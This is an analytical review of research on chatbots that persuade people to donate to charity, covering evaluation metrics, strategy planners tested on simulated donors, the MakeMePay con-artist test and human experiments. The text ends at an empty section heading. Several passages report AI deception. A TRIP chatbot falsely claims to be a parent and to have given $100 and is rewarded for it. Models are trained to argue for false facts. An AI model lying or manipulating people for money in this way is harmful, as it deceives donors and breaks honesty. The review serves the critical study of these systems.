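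Results from Jin and colleagues suggest that overlap and perceived quality can even move in opposite directions. As they trained PersuGPT on more of the human donation chats, its ROUGE-L score rose from 10.2 to 12.7, but the share of comparisons it won, with ChatGPT as judge, fell from 82.2% to 55.0%. PersuGPT may have learned the amateurs' bad habits, or ChatGPT may rate text in GPT-4's style more highly.

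Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a human text of n words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier words))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/8, perplexity is 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model can score well by assigning high probability to what persuaders usually write, which may be dull and unconvincing. Chen, Shi and colleagues rejected perplexity as a measure for RAP, partly because their training penalty distorts it and partly because several of RAP's components were never trained on the chats.

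To measure persuasiveness directly, Song and Wang trained a program to predict the donation from the persuader's messages, leaving out donations above $5. Its mean squared error was 0.1761, while the variance of the donations was 0.1663, so guessing the average donation for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The predictions still had a correlation of 0.31 with the real amounts, so the program had learned something about who gives more.

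It predicted 22.8 cents for their system's replies, 19.5 cents for replies from GPT-2 without strategies, and 23.6 cents for human replies. Its typical error was about 42 cents (the square root of 0.1761), so the three-cent difference between the two systems is not good evidence that the strategy selector would raise more money. Song and Wang used no human raters and acknowledge that manual evaluation is more reliable.

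### Checking that a reply uses its strategy

A reply that doesn't use the requested strategy is no use for comparing strategies, even if it is persuasive. Researchers studying emotion appeals, for example, would learn little from a chatbot that answers every instruction with facts about the charity.

Chen, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to check whether BART's replies matched the given strategy. The match rate was 62.4%, but the classifier had an F1 of 0.66, so they argue that its mistakes account for some of the mismatches. The match rate could also be too high. If they used the same classifier for training and testing, as seems likely, BART may have learned to include words that trigger a label without using the strategy.

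Jin and colleagues report a much higher figure. ChatGPT judged 99.1% of 600 replies consistent with their strategies. But these replies came from the conversations that GPT-4 wrote as training data, not from PersuGPT. The team also gave ChatGPT the strategy's name, so this check has the same weakness as the expert's approval of Petrova and colleagues' labels.

A blind test, in which people name the strategy themselves, would be more demanding. They should also list any other strategies they notice, because language models tend to combine several. The draft about Maria, for instance, describes the charity's reach, tells a story and stresses the impact of a gift. If replies written for different strategies share most of their content, an experiment may find no difference between them even when the strategies differ in effect.

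Nozue and colleagues' strategy counts have a related weakness. They use the strategy label that GPT-4o generated before each sentence, and a reader might have labeled the sentence differently.

### Why a high rating may not mean persuasion

Most studies ask people how persuasive a reply or chatbot is. The table compares the main results on 1-to-5 scales.

| Study | Who gave the ratings | New system | Comparison |
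|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Shi and colleagues | 108 students, after chatting | RAP: 2.72 | BART alone: 2.63 |
| Furumai and colleagues | 160 online workers, after role-playing with one of four chatbots | PersuaBot: 3.9 | GPT-3.5: 3.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three annotators, reading donation chats | PersuGPT: 3.57 | Human persuaders: 3.45 |

The differences are small and mostly uncertain. RAP's advantage was not significant, and with 51 and 57 students per group, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. But students found RAP significantly more competent (3.00 against 2.53) and wrote longer messages to it. PersuaBot's lead over GPT-3.5 was measured with 40 workers per chatbot, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.8. In Jin and colleagues' test, BlenderBot, a much smaller and older model, scored 3.46, about the same as the human persuaders.

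Raters can also favour a chatbot whose claims are less accurate. Workers who read chats with simulated sceptics gave GPT-3.5 a persuasiveness rating of 3.9 and PersuaBot 3.6, although only 64.4% of GPT-3.5's claims passed a fact-check, compared with 91.0% of PersuaBot's. Furumai and colleagues note that their real users, too, seemed to assume that the chatbots were telling the truth. An invented story can therefore raise a rating, but it may lose the charity a donation if the persuadee looks it up.

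Judging one reply at a time creates another bias, this one against questions, because a question is meant to help later in the dialogue and the judge can't see whether it does. Nozue and colleagues' chatbot usually opened with a question, such as whether the persuadee knew the charity. In first turns, it lost 48% of comparisons with the ten-strategy version and won 24%, because the judge often preferred a direct argument. Sometimes the judge had a good reason, as when the chatbot asked about something it had already been told.

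Raters are also rarely in the persuadee's position. A role-playing worker loses nothing by saying yes, and an annotator who reads someone else's chat has no donation to decide on. Several of Furumai and colleagues' users kept repeating "No, I will not donate", and all the chatbots responded by repeating themselves. One user found GPT-3.5 irritating because it asked for money in every message, which someone who read only one of those messages would not notice.

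Ratings are somewhat related to persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. The link with donations may be weaker. Shi and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of 0.15 between how persuasive users thought Jessie was and whether they donated. That analysis left out users who doubted what they had been told about whether Jessie was a person or a bot.

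*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) makes the more basic objection that correlations between people cannot show that ratings put messages in the right order. In an invented example, two replies each go to 100 people, half of whom like charities.

| Reply | People who like charities | Other people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | Rate it 5; 60% donate | Rate it 3; 20% donate | Rating 4; 40% donate |
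| Plain | Rate it 4; 70% donate | Rate it 2; 30% donate | Rating 3; 50% donate |

Across all 200 people, ratings and donations correlate at about 0.31, because people who like charities rate both replies higher and give more. But the polished reply has the higher rating, so a team that chose by rating would pick the reply that raises fewer donations.

A better inexpensive test is to assign replies at random and ask people afterwards about their own attitudes or intentions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Chen, Shi and colleagues came close to this test by asking the students in their study whether the chatbot had increased their intention to donate. RAP scored 3.19 and BART alone scored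 3.00, but the difference was not significant.

When a language model replaces human raters, its scores may not match what people find persuasive, which may itself differ from what makes them donate. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 85% of 100 pairs of simulated conversations. But *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* cites earlier research by Durmus and colleagues in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments.

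## Systems that choose the next strategy, tested on simulated donors

A chatbot that can use any strategy on request still has to decide which one to use next. Jessie worked through a fixed list, and most prompted language models choose one reply at a time. A strategy planner instead looks for the strategy that makes a donation most likely by the end of the conversation. Finding that strategy takes far more practice conversations than a research team could pay people for, so most planners practise on simulated donors, language models that play the persuadee.

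### Strategy choice as a decision problem

Researchers treat the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in sequence. It has four parts:

- the state *s*, which is the conversation so far;
- the action *a*, which is the next strategy, such as a credibility appeal;
- the transition to a new state *s′*, which depends on a reply that the planner can't fully predict;
- the reward *r*, for example 1 if the persuadee donates and 0 otherwise.

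The value Q of a strategy is the total reward the planner can expect if it uses that strategy now and chooses well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

E is the average over possible replies, the maximum is over the strategies available next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a planner has two turns left with Tom. If it asks for money now, he agrees 40% of the time, and a refusal ends the chat. If it first asks about his past giving, half the time he mentions a worry, and answering it in the next message raises the chance that he agrees to 70%. Otherwise the chance stays at 40%. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, asking about his past giving first is worth 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52, compared with 0.40 for asking for money now.

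These values are hard to estimate because ten strategies over ten turns allow ten billion sequences, and people have labelled only 300 chats. Imitating human persuaders doesn't solve this. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, trained several models to predict a persuader's next dialogue act, and the models reached 18–25% accuracy at best. The persuaders were also amateurs, so even a model that imitated them perfectly would only repeat amateur choices.

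### Looking ahead with tree search

Yu, Chen and Yu therefore built GDP-Zero, which needs no training. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from computer Go, to try out possible continuations before each reply. ChatGPT writes both sides of these imagined conversations and also estimates how well they are going. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the real conversation, the program repeatedly follows the strategy with the highest selection score until it reaches a point it has not explored.
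2. **Expansion.** It asks ChatGPT 15 times which strategy should come next and turns the answers into probabilities.
3. **Evaluation.** It adds a question about donating to the imagined chat and has ChatGPT answer ten times as the persuadee. Each answer scores between −1 for a refusal and 1 for a donation, and the average is the value of that point.
4. **Backpropagation.** It updates the visit count N and the average value Q of every strategy along the path.

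After the last simulation, GDP-Zero picks the strategy with the most visits and sends the version of the message that did best in the imagined chats. The selection score is:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

ΣN is the total number of visits to all strategies at that point. The first term favours strategies that have done well and the second favours those with few visits. The constant c sets the balance between them, and Yu and colleagues use 1.

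In an invented search with two strategies, the credibility appeal has six visits and an average value of 0.40, and the emotion appeal has three visits and an average of 0.30. ΣN is 9, so the scores are:

- credibility: 0.40 + 3/7 = 0.83
- emotion: 0.30 + 3/4 = 1.05

The program tries the emotion appeal again because it has less evidence about that appeal, even though the appeal's average is lower. The imagined Tom reacts badly, with a value of −0.10. The emotion appeal now has four visits and an average of 0.20. The new scores are 0.85 for credibility and 0.83 for emotion, so the next simulation goes back to credibility. If the search stopped here, the program would choose credibility because it has six visits and emotion has four.

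The usual version of this formula also multiplies the second term by the model's initial probability for the strategy. Yu and colleagues compute that probability in the expansion step but leave it out of their printed formula. Including it can change the result. If ChatGPT had given credibility a probability of 70% and emotion 30%, the first two scores would have been 0.70 and 0.53, and the program would not have gone back to the emotion appeal.

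Conversation is also less predictable than Go, where a move always leads to the same board. One unlikely reply from the imagined Tom could distort everything after it. GDP-Zero therefore keeps its counts for each sequence of strategies rather than for particular wording, and stores up to three versions of the conversation per sequence.

The search is slow. In live chats, Yu and colleagues limited it to ten simulations per reply, which took about 35 seconds. Fifty simulations took more than 12 minutes. With seven dialogue acts to choose from, ten simulations allow little more than one try each, so the live version could hardly look several turns ahead.

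When ChatGPT judged single replies, it preferred GDP-Zero with 50 simulations to plain ChatGPT in 59% of comparisons. With ten simulations, it did so in 51% to 58%, depending on another setting. ChatGPT also tended to prefer longer replies. Crowdworkers who chatted with the systems found GDP-Zero more convincing than plain ChatGPT (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). They put their chance of donating at 79% with GDP-Zero and 73% with plain ChatGPT, but with about 40 people per system this difference was not significant.

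### Planners that practise in advance

A planner trained beforehand can choose strategies quickly during a chat. The usual baseline is PPDPP, in which a small language model picks the strategy and a large one writes the reply. The small model is first trained to copy human persuaders, then trained further through conversations with one simulated persuadee.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, argue that a system that practises with only one partner learns habits that fail with other people. Their planner, TRIP, practises with 40 simulated donors. Each has one of the Big Five personality traits, one of four decision-making styles, and instructions to use the seven resisting strategies that Dutt and colleagues found in human chats. At each turn, GPT-3.5 guesses what the donor wants and will do next, and TRIP uses these guesses to help choose its next strategy.

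TRIP earns 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and loses 0.1 per turn so that it doesn't drag the conversation out. It learns by a standard method called REINFORCE:

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π is the probability the planner gives to the strategy it used, θ stands for the planner's adjustable numbers, R is the reward from that turn onwards, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes a strategy more likely if the chat ended well and less likely if it ended badly. A useless remark in a successful chat also becomes more likely, which is one reason training takes 1,000 conversations.

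The team tested TRIP on 300 simulated donors. After every turn they asked the donor whether it would be interested in donating, and they counted a yes within ten turns as a success. TRIP succeeded with 55% of donors, PPDPP with 32% and a plain prompt with 9%. TRIP's success rate fell to 44% when it was trained on only one simulated donor, and to 51% when it had no guesses about the donor's thoughts.

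Practicing with varied partners therefore seems to help. But the test donors came from the same 20 combinations of trait and style as the practice donors, and used the same list of objections. The result shows that TRIP can handle new simulated donors of familiar types, which is easier than handling real people.

TRIP's rewards also don't depend on honesty. In one published chat, a donor mentions having children. TRIP begins its reply "As a parent myself" and adds that it has given $100. A simulated donor has no way to check these claims, so a planner can earn rewards for lying.

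#### Guessing the donor's personality

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a planner that estimates the persuadee's personality after each exchange. A program turns the latest messages into 81 numbers that represent traits and background, and a neural network uses these numbers and the conversation to estimate Q for 27 strategies. The reward gives a weight of 0.4 to agreeing, 0.4 to the amount donated and −0.2 to changing one's mind. The penalty for changing one's mind is sensible because many human persuadees promised money and then gave none.

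The evaluation is much weaker than the design. Mistral-7B, a small open model, plays the donor without a fixed personality, so the planner has no true personality to discover. Separate programs read each conversation and predict the three parts of the reward, including the donation, which the researchers never observe. On human chats, these programs explained about 1% of the variation in agreement, 16% in donations and 6% in changes of mind.

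Versions of the planner with and without personality estimates each ran in 240 simulated chats. Versions with the estimates generally collected more predicted reward, but the predictions are too poor to show whether those versions would raise more money. In the paper's example, the chatbot asks the simulated donor for an amount, and the donor replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The system labels this reply as an offer to donate, although the donor has started playing the persuader.

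### Learning from recorded conversations

Another way to build a planner is to find out which sequences of strategies worked in past chats. *METRO* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the PersuasionForGood collection. A language model labels each persuader turn and uses the persuadee's reaction to judge whether the turn worked. It then writes a rule, such as what to do or avoid when the persuadee shows doubt. METRO also sorts moments in these chats into 150 groups of similar situations and records which strategies followed and how the chats ended.

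A sequence that succeeded in its only attempt may just have been lucky. METRO therefore scores sequences partly by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for their success rate, which is about 21% for one success in one attempt and about 58% for 16 in 20. During a new chat, METRO finds the most similar group and gives the language model that group's best sequence and five relevant rules.

The team calls these chats expert transcripts, though it acknowledges that the speakers were probably ordinary people. A more serious problem is reverse causation, as when a matching offer follows a promise to give instead of prompting it. The cautious estimate protects against errors from small samples but doesn't correct for reverse causation.

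METRO persuaded 78% of 200 simulated donors within eight turns. The next best system, PRINCIPLES, persuaded 77%, a difference of two donors. PPDPP reached 73%, GDP-Zero 66% and a plain prompt 62%. A language model judged success from the donor's final attitude, and again no money was donated.

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) also learns from recorded conversations, in a scenario where an operator phones residents during a wildfire and urges them to evacuate. The planner chooses among several operator styles, each drawn from conversations with one type of resident, such as a man who won't interrupt his work. It estimates Q for each style from the resident's recent messages, with a reward of 1 if the resident finally agrees to leave. The learning method avoids relying on value estimates for choices that never occur in the recordings, since these would be guesses.

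### Training on which strategy worked

A model can also learn to choose strategies without a separate planner. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had models argue for false facts, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris when he had worked in Munich. Another copy of the same model was the listener. The team tried 11 strategies on each fact and paired messages that convinced the listener with messages that did not. They then trained the persuader to prefer the successful ones by minimising:

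−log σ(β × log(p₊ / p₋))

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the model gives to the successful and failed messages, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. The loss shrinks as the successful message becomes more likely relative to the failed one. Jin and colleagues trained PersuGPT on simulated conversations in a similar way.

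The table shows how often each model convinced its listener on 1,919 new facts. "Fluency" means instructing the untrained model to make the claim easy to take in.

| Model | No strategy named, before training | No strategy named, after training | Told to use fluency, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 53.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% |

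Training barely changed the results when the model had to choose its own strategy, and it made Qwen worse. A planner is only worth having if it beats the best fixed choice, and a single fixed instruction worked better for all three models. This was so even though, as the team argues, no strategy was best for every fact in their results.

The choice of strategy had a large effect on these listeners. Llama's success rate ranged from 13% when it tried to cut the listener off from other information to 42% when it used scarcity. But scarcity raised the rate by only one or two points for Qwen and Falcon. If the ranking of strategies changes from one model to another, a ranking from any one model is a poor guide to which strategies persuade people.

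### MakeMePay

AI developers also test whether one model can get money out of another, usually to measure a risk. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the model being tested plays a con artist. According to Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a second model, the "mark", has an imaginary $100 and can donate some or all of it.

OpenAI ran the test on o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* gives o1's success rate as about 25% before OpenAI added safety measures and about 11% afterwards. The score therefore depends on how readily a model plays a con artist as well as how persuasive it is. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, was far better than o1 at getting money from GPT-4o, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 is better at convincing other AIs to give it money*, a reposted news story. It succeeded by asking for modest sums, much like the human persuaders who wrote that every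 little helps.

The choice of mark may matter even more. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of a 1% success rate for GPT-4o as the con artist. When they ran the test with Claude 3.5, apparently as the mark, GPT-4o succeeded 36% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 40%. Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable, so they can't show a trend over time.

Li and colleagues also used MakeMePay to test whether training on simulated insurance sales conversations carries over to asking for donations. After this training, the success rate on MakeMePay rose from 14% to 30% for Mistral-7B, from 18% to 30% for Baidu's ERNIE-Lite and from 40% to 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. The simulated donors also broke off fewer conversations. This is evidence of transfer between two simulations, though the models may simply have become more willing to keep asking.

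Researchers outside OpenAI can still run MakeMePay. Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, includes a version that works with any developer's models. All the scores above come from models that are several generations old, so they don't show how today's models would do.

### Whether simulated donors behave like people

Two of the teams tested several of the same systems, so comparing their results shows how much those results depend on the simulated donors. METRO's team also had five colleagues chat with each system 12 times. The table gives the success rates.

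| System | TRIP's simulated donors | METRO's simulated donors | METRO's human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 9% | 62% | 33% |
| Prompt that asks for an analysis first | 18% | 68% | 53% |
| Prompt with advice from a second model | 17% | 62% | 58% |
| GDP-Zero | 25% | 66% | 60% |
| PPDPP | 32% | 73% | 63% |
| TRIP | 55% | not tested | not tested |
| METRO | not tested | 78% | 66% |

PPDPP beats the plain prompt in every column, which is some support for planning. But the plain prompt's success rate is almost seven times as high with one set of simulated donors as with the other. A success rate on simulated donors therefore means little by itself, and even the gap between two systems can change a lot with the set of donors.

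The human column is weak evidence too. The testers were volunteers from the researchers' circle, and they only pretended to donate. One ended a chat by saying they were in a hurry and pretending to give 50 cents. METRO leads PPDPP in this column by only one or two chats.

Results for agreeable simulated donors also differ between tests. PPDPP persuaded 18% of them in TRIP's test and 98% in METRO's, although METRO followed TRIP's procedure for creating personalities. Among Wang and colleagues' human persuadees, the more agreeable ones gave more often, but in TRIP's test, agreeable donors were harder to persuade than average. A planner trained on TRIP's donors could therefore wrongly learn that agreeable people are less likely to give.

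#### Simulated and human residents

The most direct comparison comes from the evacuation study. Zhang, Das and colleagues tested three operators on residents played by GPT-4o-mini, and then on residents played by people. The first operator was DiPS, the second used a plain prompt, and the third drew on all the recorded conversations without choosing a style. These are the counts for the nine residents that appear in both tests:

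| Operator | Simulated residents who agreed | Human role-players who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |
| Plain prompt | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| All recordings, no choice of style | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |

The researchers average the rates for the nine residents, which gives DiPS 79% and the plain prompt 74% in the tests with people. DiPS came last in simulation and first with people, but it beat the plain prompt by two conversations. The samples are too small to establish either ranking.

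The differences are larger for some individual residents. The simulated Mary, a 77-year-old who lives with a small dog, refused to leave in all three chats with DiPS, while people playing her agreed in seven out of eight. With the operator that drew on all the recordings, the simulated Mary agreed in all three chats, while people playing her agreed in two out of eight.

People also made demands that the chatbot operators handled badly. The operators succeeded in 77–84% of chats where the human player followed the expected script, but in 47–60% where the player departed from it. For instance, Ross, a driver stranded with elderly passengers, needs someone to send a vehicle, but the operators often reassured him without clearly arranging one.

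The researchers then rewrote the simulated residents. The new Ross, for example, agreed to leave only after hearing a concrete transport plan. DiPS succeeded 92% of the time with the new residents and the plain prompt 88%, the same order as in the human test. This doesn't validate the simulation, because the researchers already knew the human results and had improved DiPS at the same time by giving it descriptions of residents' concerns. They would need to test a new group of people to learn whether the revised simulation predicts how people respond.

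The revised simulation includes a useful test of strategy choice. An operator that picked a style at random each turn succeeded 78% of the time, and one that kept to an unsuitable style 51%. For these simulated residents, a bad choice made success much less likely, while a learned choice was only slightly better than letting the language model choose.

#### Why simulations can mislead

Language models tend to be agreeable and easy to persuade, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave their simulated donors explicit objections. The donors' resistance therefore depends on how the researchers word the instructions, and nobody has matched it to the resistance of real persuadees. The team did compare its simulated users with ten real ones. Judges found the simulated replies more natural in 45% of single-turn comparisons and the human ones in 18%. The team took this as a sign of reliability, but it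 shows only that the simulated donors write fluently, not that they agree to donate when a person would.

The same model often has several roles. In GDP-Zero, ChatGPT writes the persuader's messages, simulates the donor's replies and estimates the chance of a donation, and in one test it was also the judge. In TRIP, GPT-3.5 predicts what a simulated donor is thinking, and the donor is also GPT-3.5. This should be easier than predicting what a person is thinking, so part of TRIP's advantage may disappear with human donors.

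A planner can also adapt too closely to the simulated user it practices with. In a related test on haggling over prices, PPDPP practiced with a single simulated user, and its performance with others fell after about 600 conversations.

Automated judges make errors that can favour one system over another. In the first evacuation test, GPT-4o-mini and human annotators agreed on whether the resident would leave in 83% of DiPS's chats, but in 67% of the other operators' chats. GPT-4o-mini often didn't count conditional agreements that the annotators accepted. If one system's chats tend to end in clear answers and another's in vague ones, such a judge could change which system ranks higher.

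Simulated donors have no money at stake when they agree to donate. If they broke their promises as often as Wang and colleagues' persuadees did (37%), METRO's 78% would fall to about 49%, though the real figure could be higher or lower.

Li and colleagues report that a voice model trained on their simulated insurance conversations raised the conversion rate among real customers from 1.83% with the older system to 2.24%. But the older system used separate programs to write the text and to speak it, so the gain could have come from a smoother voice rather than better persuasion.

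A more informative check would simulate each persuadee in the PersuasionForGood collection from their questionnaire answers, give the simulation the conversation up to the last few turns, and use it to predict whether that person donated. If these predictions were no more accurate than those from a simple count of objections, a planner that learned to persuade the simulations would have learned little about people.

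## Experiments in which chatbots ask people for real money

A few teams have given people real money to keep or donate, and randomly assigned each person to a partner or a version of a chatbot. Random assignment removes the confounding that weakens the evidence from recorded chats, but only for comparisons between the assigned groups. The best-known finding of the first such experiment may still be confounded, because it compares groups that were not randomly assigned.

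### Jessie, with and without a bot label

Shi and colleagues had Jessie, their chatbot with a fixed agenda of appeals, talk to 790 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker earned $2 for about 15 minutes of surveys and chat, and Jessie asked them to give some of that money to Save the Children. As in the human chats, workers entered their donation privately at the end. Nobody could take part twice.

The team randomly varied the name in front of every message and the questions that opened the conversation. The name was either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". Jessie opened with two personal questions (such as "Do you have kids?"), two non-personal ones (such as "Have you heard of Save the Children?"), all four, or none. That made eight groups of about 100 people. The choice of questions made no significant difference to how many people donated.

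Overall, 45% of participants donated. The rate was 54% with Wang and colleagues' human persuaders, but the two figures are hard to compare because the studies recruited different people at different times, and Shi's team removed participants who typed fewer than 50 words. Jessie's effect on donations is also unknown, because it asked everyone to donate and there was no comparison group to show how many would have given anyway.

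The label hardly changed whether people thought Jessie was human. Among those shown "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% said afterwards that they had talked to a human, compared with 34.3% of those shown "Jessie". The label appeared at least ten times in each chat, so most of these people must have seen it and trusted their own impression instead. One participant thought Jessie was human because it reminded them to exit the chat. Another suspected a bot because the replies came so quickly. The label also made no clear difference to donations in the full sample, which is unsurprising given how little it affected belief.

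#### The link between seeming human and donations

Shi and colleagues then found that people who thought Jessie was human donated more often. The regression coefficient was 0.44, meaning their odds of donating were 1.55 times as high. With an overall donation rate of 45%, that is roughly the difference between 41% and 52%. The team concludes that perceived identity matters more than the label, and recommends making chatbots more human-like.

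However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned. Jessie's classification errors would make people both suspect a bot and lose patience with it. If the chat went smoothly, they would have more reason to think they were talking to a person and perhaps be more inclined to give. Trusting people may also be more likely both to believe their partner is human and to donate. And the survey asked about Jessie's identity after the chat, when many people had already agreed to donate, and someone who has just promised $2 may prefer to think that a person asked for it.

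The team also reports an effect of the label itself, but only after dropping everyone who disbelieved it. In this reduced dataset, the odds of a donation were 0.59 times as high with "Jessie (bot)" as with "Jessie". The dataset keeps people who saw "Jessie" only if they thought it was human, and people who saw "Jessie (bot)" only if they thought it was a bot. The label and the belief are then the same variable, so the comparison is no longer randomised and has all the problems described above.

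An invented example shows how large a false effect this can create. Suppose the label has no effect. In both groups, 35% of people have a chat that goes well and think Jessie is human, and 52% of them donate. The other 65% think Jessie is a bot, and 41% of them donate. Both groups then have a donation rate of about 45%. After the researchers drop the disbelievers, the "Jessie" group contains only people whose chats went well, and the "Jessie (bot)" group contains only the others. The bot label now appears to lower the donation rate by 11 percentage points.

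The same caution applies to the findings about personal questions. These questions were associated with more donations among people who thought Jessie was human than among those who thought it was a bot. Shi and colleagues suggest that people dislike personal questions from a machine. That is plausible, but some people may have thought Jessie was human because it replied sensibly to their answers, such as a remark about their children.

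People who saw only the name "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. The team explains this with the "uncanny valley", the idea that something almost human makes people uneasy. If the explanation is right, hiding a chatbot's identity is a poor tactic, because about two-thirds of the people who saw only the name worked out that Jessie was a bot.

In the reduced dataset, people who thought Jessie was human also had about twice the odds of giving a different amount from the one they had agreed to in the chat. Shi and colleagues suggest that people make generous offers to save face in front of another person. If so, people may promise more than they give when a chatbot seems human.

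### What happens when people know it is an AI

A better way to study beliefs about the partner is to assign them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that did this, which Tomaino published with Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever position the participant held.

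People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had either no real opinions or fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI, and that this left them more open to its arguments.

This is the opposite of the pattern in the Jessie experiment, and it comes from a stronger design. Still, a donation chatbot might not raise more money by announcing that it is a chatbot. People in Tomaino's studies defended an opinion, whereas a persuadee in a donation chat mostly has to decide whether to give money. Tian and colleagues found that most people who gave nothing in the human chats never openly objected, so a fall in arguing might not change donations much. Refusing a person can also be more awkward than refusing a machine.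 No experiment has yet tested whether less arguing and easier refusal push donations in opposite directions.

Other studies of beliefs and opinions mostly find that the source makes little difference. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which GPT-4o talked with 955 people and argued against a conspiracy theory or other doubtful belief that each of them held. The researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points, and in the other beliefs by about 6, whichever they were told. The "expert" description was not very convincing, though, since only 45% of the people given it described their partner as human.

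Labels on written messages seem no more effective. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) state their finding in the title of their paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, researchers discussing their own experiment also report little evidence that people were persuaded because the source was an AI.

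A debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues did find a difference, in the same direction as Tomaino's. According to the magazine Reason, people who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who believed they were debating a human. The researchers speculate that losing to a machine hurts less. But participants guessed for themselves whether their opponent was an AI, as they did with Jessie, and those facing an AI guessed correctly three times out of four. The style of the AI's arguments may have both revealed that it was an AI and made the arguments more persuasive.

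The evidence on disclosure and giving is more limited. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three studies in which people knew that an AI had produced the appeal. In the first, with 345 participants, an AI fundraiser's appeal received an average of 69.8 out of 100 tokens when the story was in the first person and 44.8 when it was in the third. People will evidently consider an appeal they know was produced by an AI, and its wording may matter a great deal, but the tokens measured intentions rather than real gifts.

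The only remaining evidence on real donations is the comparison between Jessie's two labels across all 790 people. It gives no clear sign that disclosure reduces giving, but it is a weak test because the label changed almost nobody's belief. In a stronger test, the chatbot would explain what it is, and researchers would check that people believed it, then compare everyone by what they had been told, including those who doubted it.

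### Claude against professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a chatbot can raise money. In its fourth study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers to get people to donate part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children.

The researchers tried to give the human canvassers a good chance. They came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Together they held 1,020 of the conversations, which gave them far more practice than the amateurs in Wang and colleagues' collection had.

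A program randomly assigned each participant on arrival to chat with Claude, with a canvasser, or, as a control, with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive chats lasted a median of five turns and ten minutes. Everyone could then donate any share of the bonus. Unlike the Jessie experiment, this design measures how a conversation about the charity affected donations, compared with an unrelated chat. The team also registered its main comparison in advance, so it could not choose the most flattering one afterwards.

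One percentage point of a £1 bonus is one penny per person. The November 2026 version of the paper puts the increase over the control group at 21.3 points for Claude and 6.6 for the canvassers, or about £213 and £66 for every 1,000 people. An earlier version gives somewhat smaller figures, along with their uncertainty:

| Comparison | November 2026 version | Earlier version (95% confidence interval) |
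|---|---|---|
| Claude against control | 21.3p | 17.2p (11.3p to 23.1p) |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6p | 6.4p (0.0p to 12.8p) |
| Claude against canvassers | 14.7p, by subtraction | 10.8p (6.4p to 15.1p) |

Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio is 3.2 in the newer figures and 2.7 in the older ones. Both ratios are uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and, in the earlier analysis, only just distinguishable from zero. Claude could be anywhere from about ten times to about twice as effective, depending on whether the canvassers truly raised two pence or ten pence more than the control chat. The difference in pence between Claude and the canvassers is a safer summary, and it clearly favours Claude in both versions.

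Claude persuaded a larger share of people to give than the canvassers did, by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors gave an average of 12.9p more. In an invented example, if 70 of every 100 people gave the canvassers an average of 50p, the charity would receive £35. Claude would raise £47.80, from 76 people giving an average of 62.9p. About £9 of the extra £12.80 would come from the first 70 people giving more, and the rest from the six additional donors. The difference in gift size is a little less reliable than the difference in the share of people who gave, because it compares two groups of donors who may differ. If the extra people Claude persuaded were reluctant and gave little, they would have lowered its average.

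#### How much the strategy contributed

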